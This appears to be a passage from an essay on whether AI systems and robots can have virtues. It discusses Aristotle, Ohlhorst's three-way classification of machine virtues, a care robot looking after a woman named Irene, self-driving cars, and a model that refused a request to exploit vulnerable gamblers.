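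There is a slightly stronger case for feeling and choice in language models. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for ways to increase "engagement" among young, lower-income players who were spending heavily on a game of chance. The model refused, and its "anger" vector was active while it reasoned about the harm. Aristotle thought that a good-tempered person gets angry at the right things, and this request is plausibly one of them. But the refusal presumably came from training, and it doesn't show whether the model could come to question what it was trained to value.

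Aristotle's contrast between crafts and virtuous acts is a harder problem for machine virtue. Sison and Redín classify everything machines do as craft, or *production*, rather than *action*. People judge production by its result, but they judge action by the agent as well. Virtue also concerns the whole person, not just one field as skill in production does.

### Virtues that belong to machines

One can accept all this and still deny that it matters, because a machine's virtues need not be human ones. In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst credits Kari Gwen Coleman (2001) with the first explicit list of virtues for computational agents. Coleman thought that most of these virtues would be practical traits that help users reach their goals, and that machines should aim at human wellbeing because they have no moral standing of their own.

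Ohlhorst starts from a very broad definition of virtues as excellent dispositions and sorts them along three dimensions:

| Dimension | What it settles | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The area in which the trait is excellent | Moral, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), aesthetic or practical |
| Norm | What makes the trait excellent | The agent's own nature, the example of admirable people, an outside value, flourishing, harmony in a community, or nothing further |
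| Mode | How the trait works | *Reliabilist*, by dependably producing good results, or *responsibilist*, through good motives |

The care robot's steadiness when it lifts Irene is a practical, reliabilist virtue. It could also be excellent by the standard of what the robot *is*, since its arms never tire. Ohlhorst thinks this standard is the most promising one for existing systems because it starts from what they can do. Stenseke's agents are judged by an outside value, despite his talk of flourishing, because their designers decide what counts as good for them.

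The classification makes it easier to see where views conflict. Constantinescu and Crisp deny that machines have moral virtues in the responsibilist mode, so calling the robot a dependable lifter doesn't contradict them. Ohlhorst acknowledges the distinction, comparing the virtues of the AI systems he discusses to those of a knife rather than a knight.

The reply is most convincing for something like a self-driving car. A good driver notices cyclists, leaves them room and doesn't tailgate, even when a passenger is late. A car that does all this dependably is excellent in its role, and cyclists are no less safe for its not caring about them. But a getaway car could drive just as well, so excellence in a role doesn't make something good if the role is bad. And if a careful driver kills a child through no fault of her own, people expect her to be horrified and would think less of her if she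 weren't. The car would feel nothing, and the child's parents would have to look for remorse from the people who built it. So the reply does change the subject from whether the car is good to whether it drives well, though for most purposes people wanted to know how well it drives.

Whether the care robot needs feeling depends on its role. Lifting, washing and handing out medicine don't require it, just as driving doesn't. But if the home bought the robot to keep Irene company, she may want someone who is glad to see her. Being glad is then part of the role, and the objection about feeling applies again. Constantinescu and Crisp likewise deny that robots can be friends in Aristotle's best sense, which needs goodwill on both sides.

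A standard based on harmony partly solves this problem. Ohlhorst cites Liu, who used surveys about care robots to argue that such machines need virtues that support good relations among people, and between people and machines. A robot that entertained Irene so well that her daughter stopped visiting would fail by this standard, while one that reminded her daughter to call would do better. The standard is moral and not just technical, and the robot can meet it without feeling anything. But Irene still wouldn't have a companion who is fond of her. A manufacturer can truthfully call the robot patient if he means that its twentieth answer will be as gentle as its first, but the word is misleading if her family takes it to mean that the robot doesn't mind being asked because it likes her.
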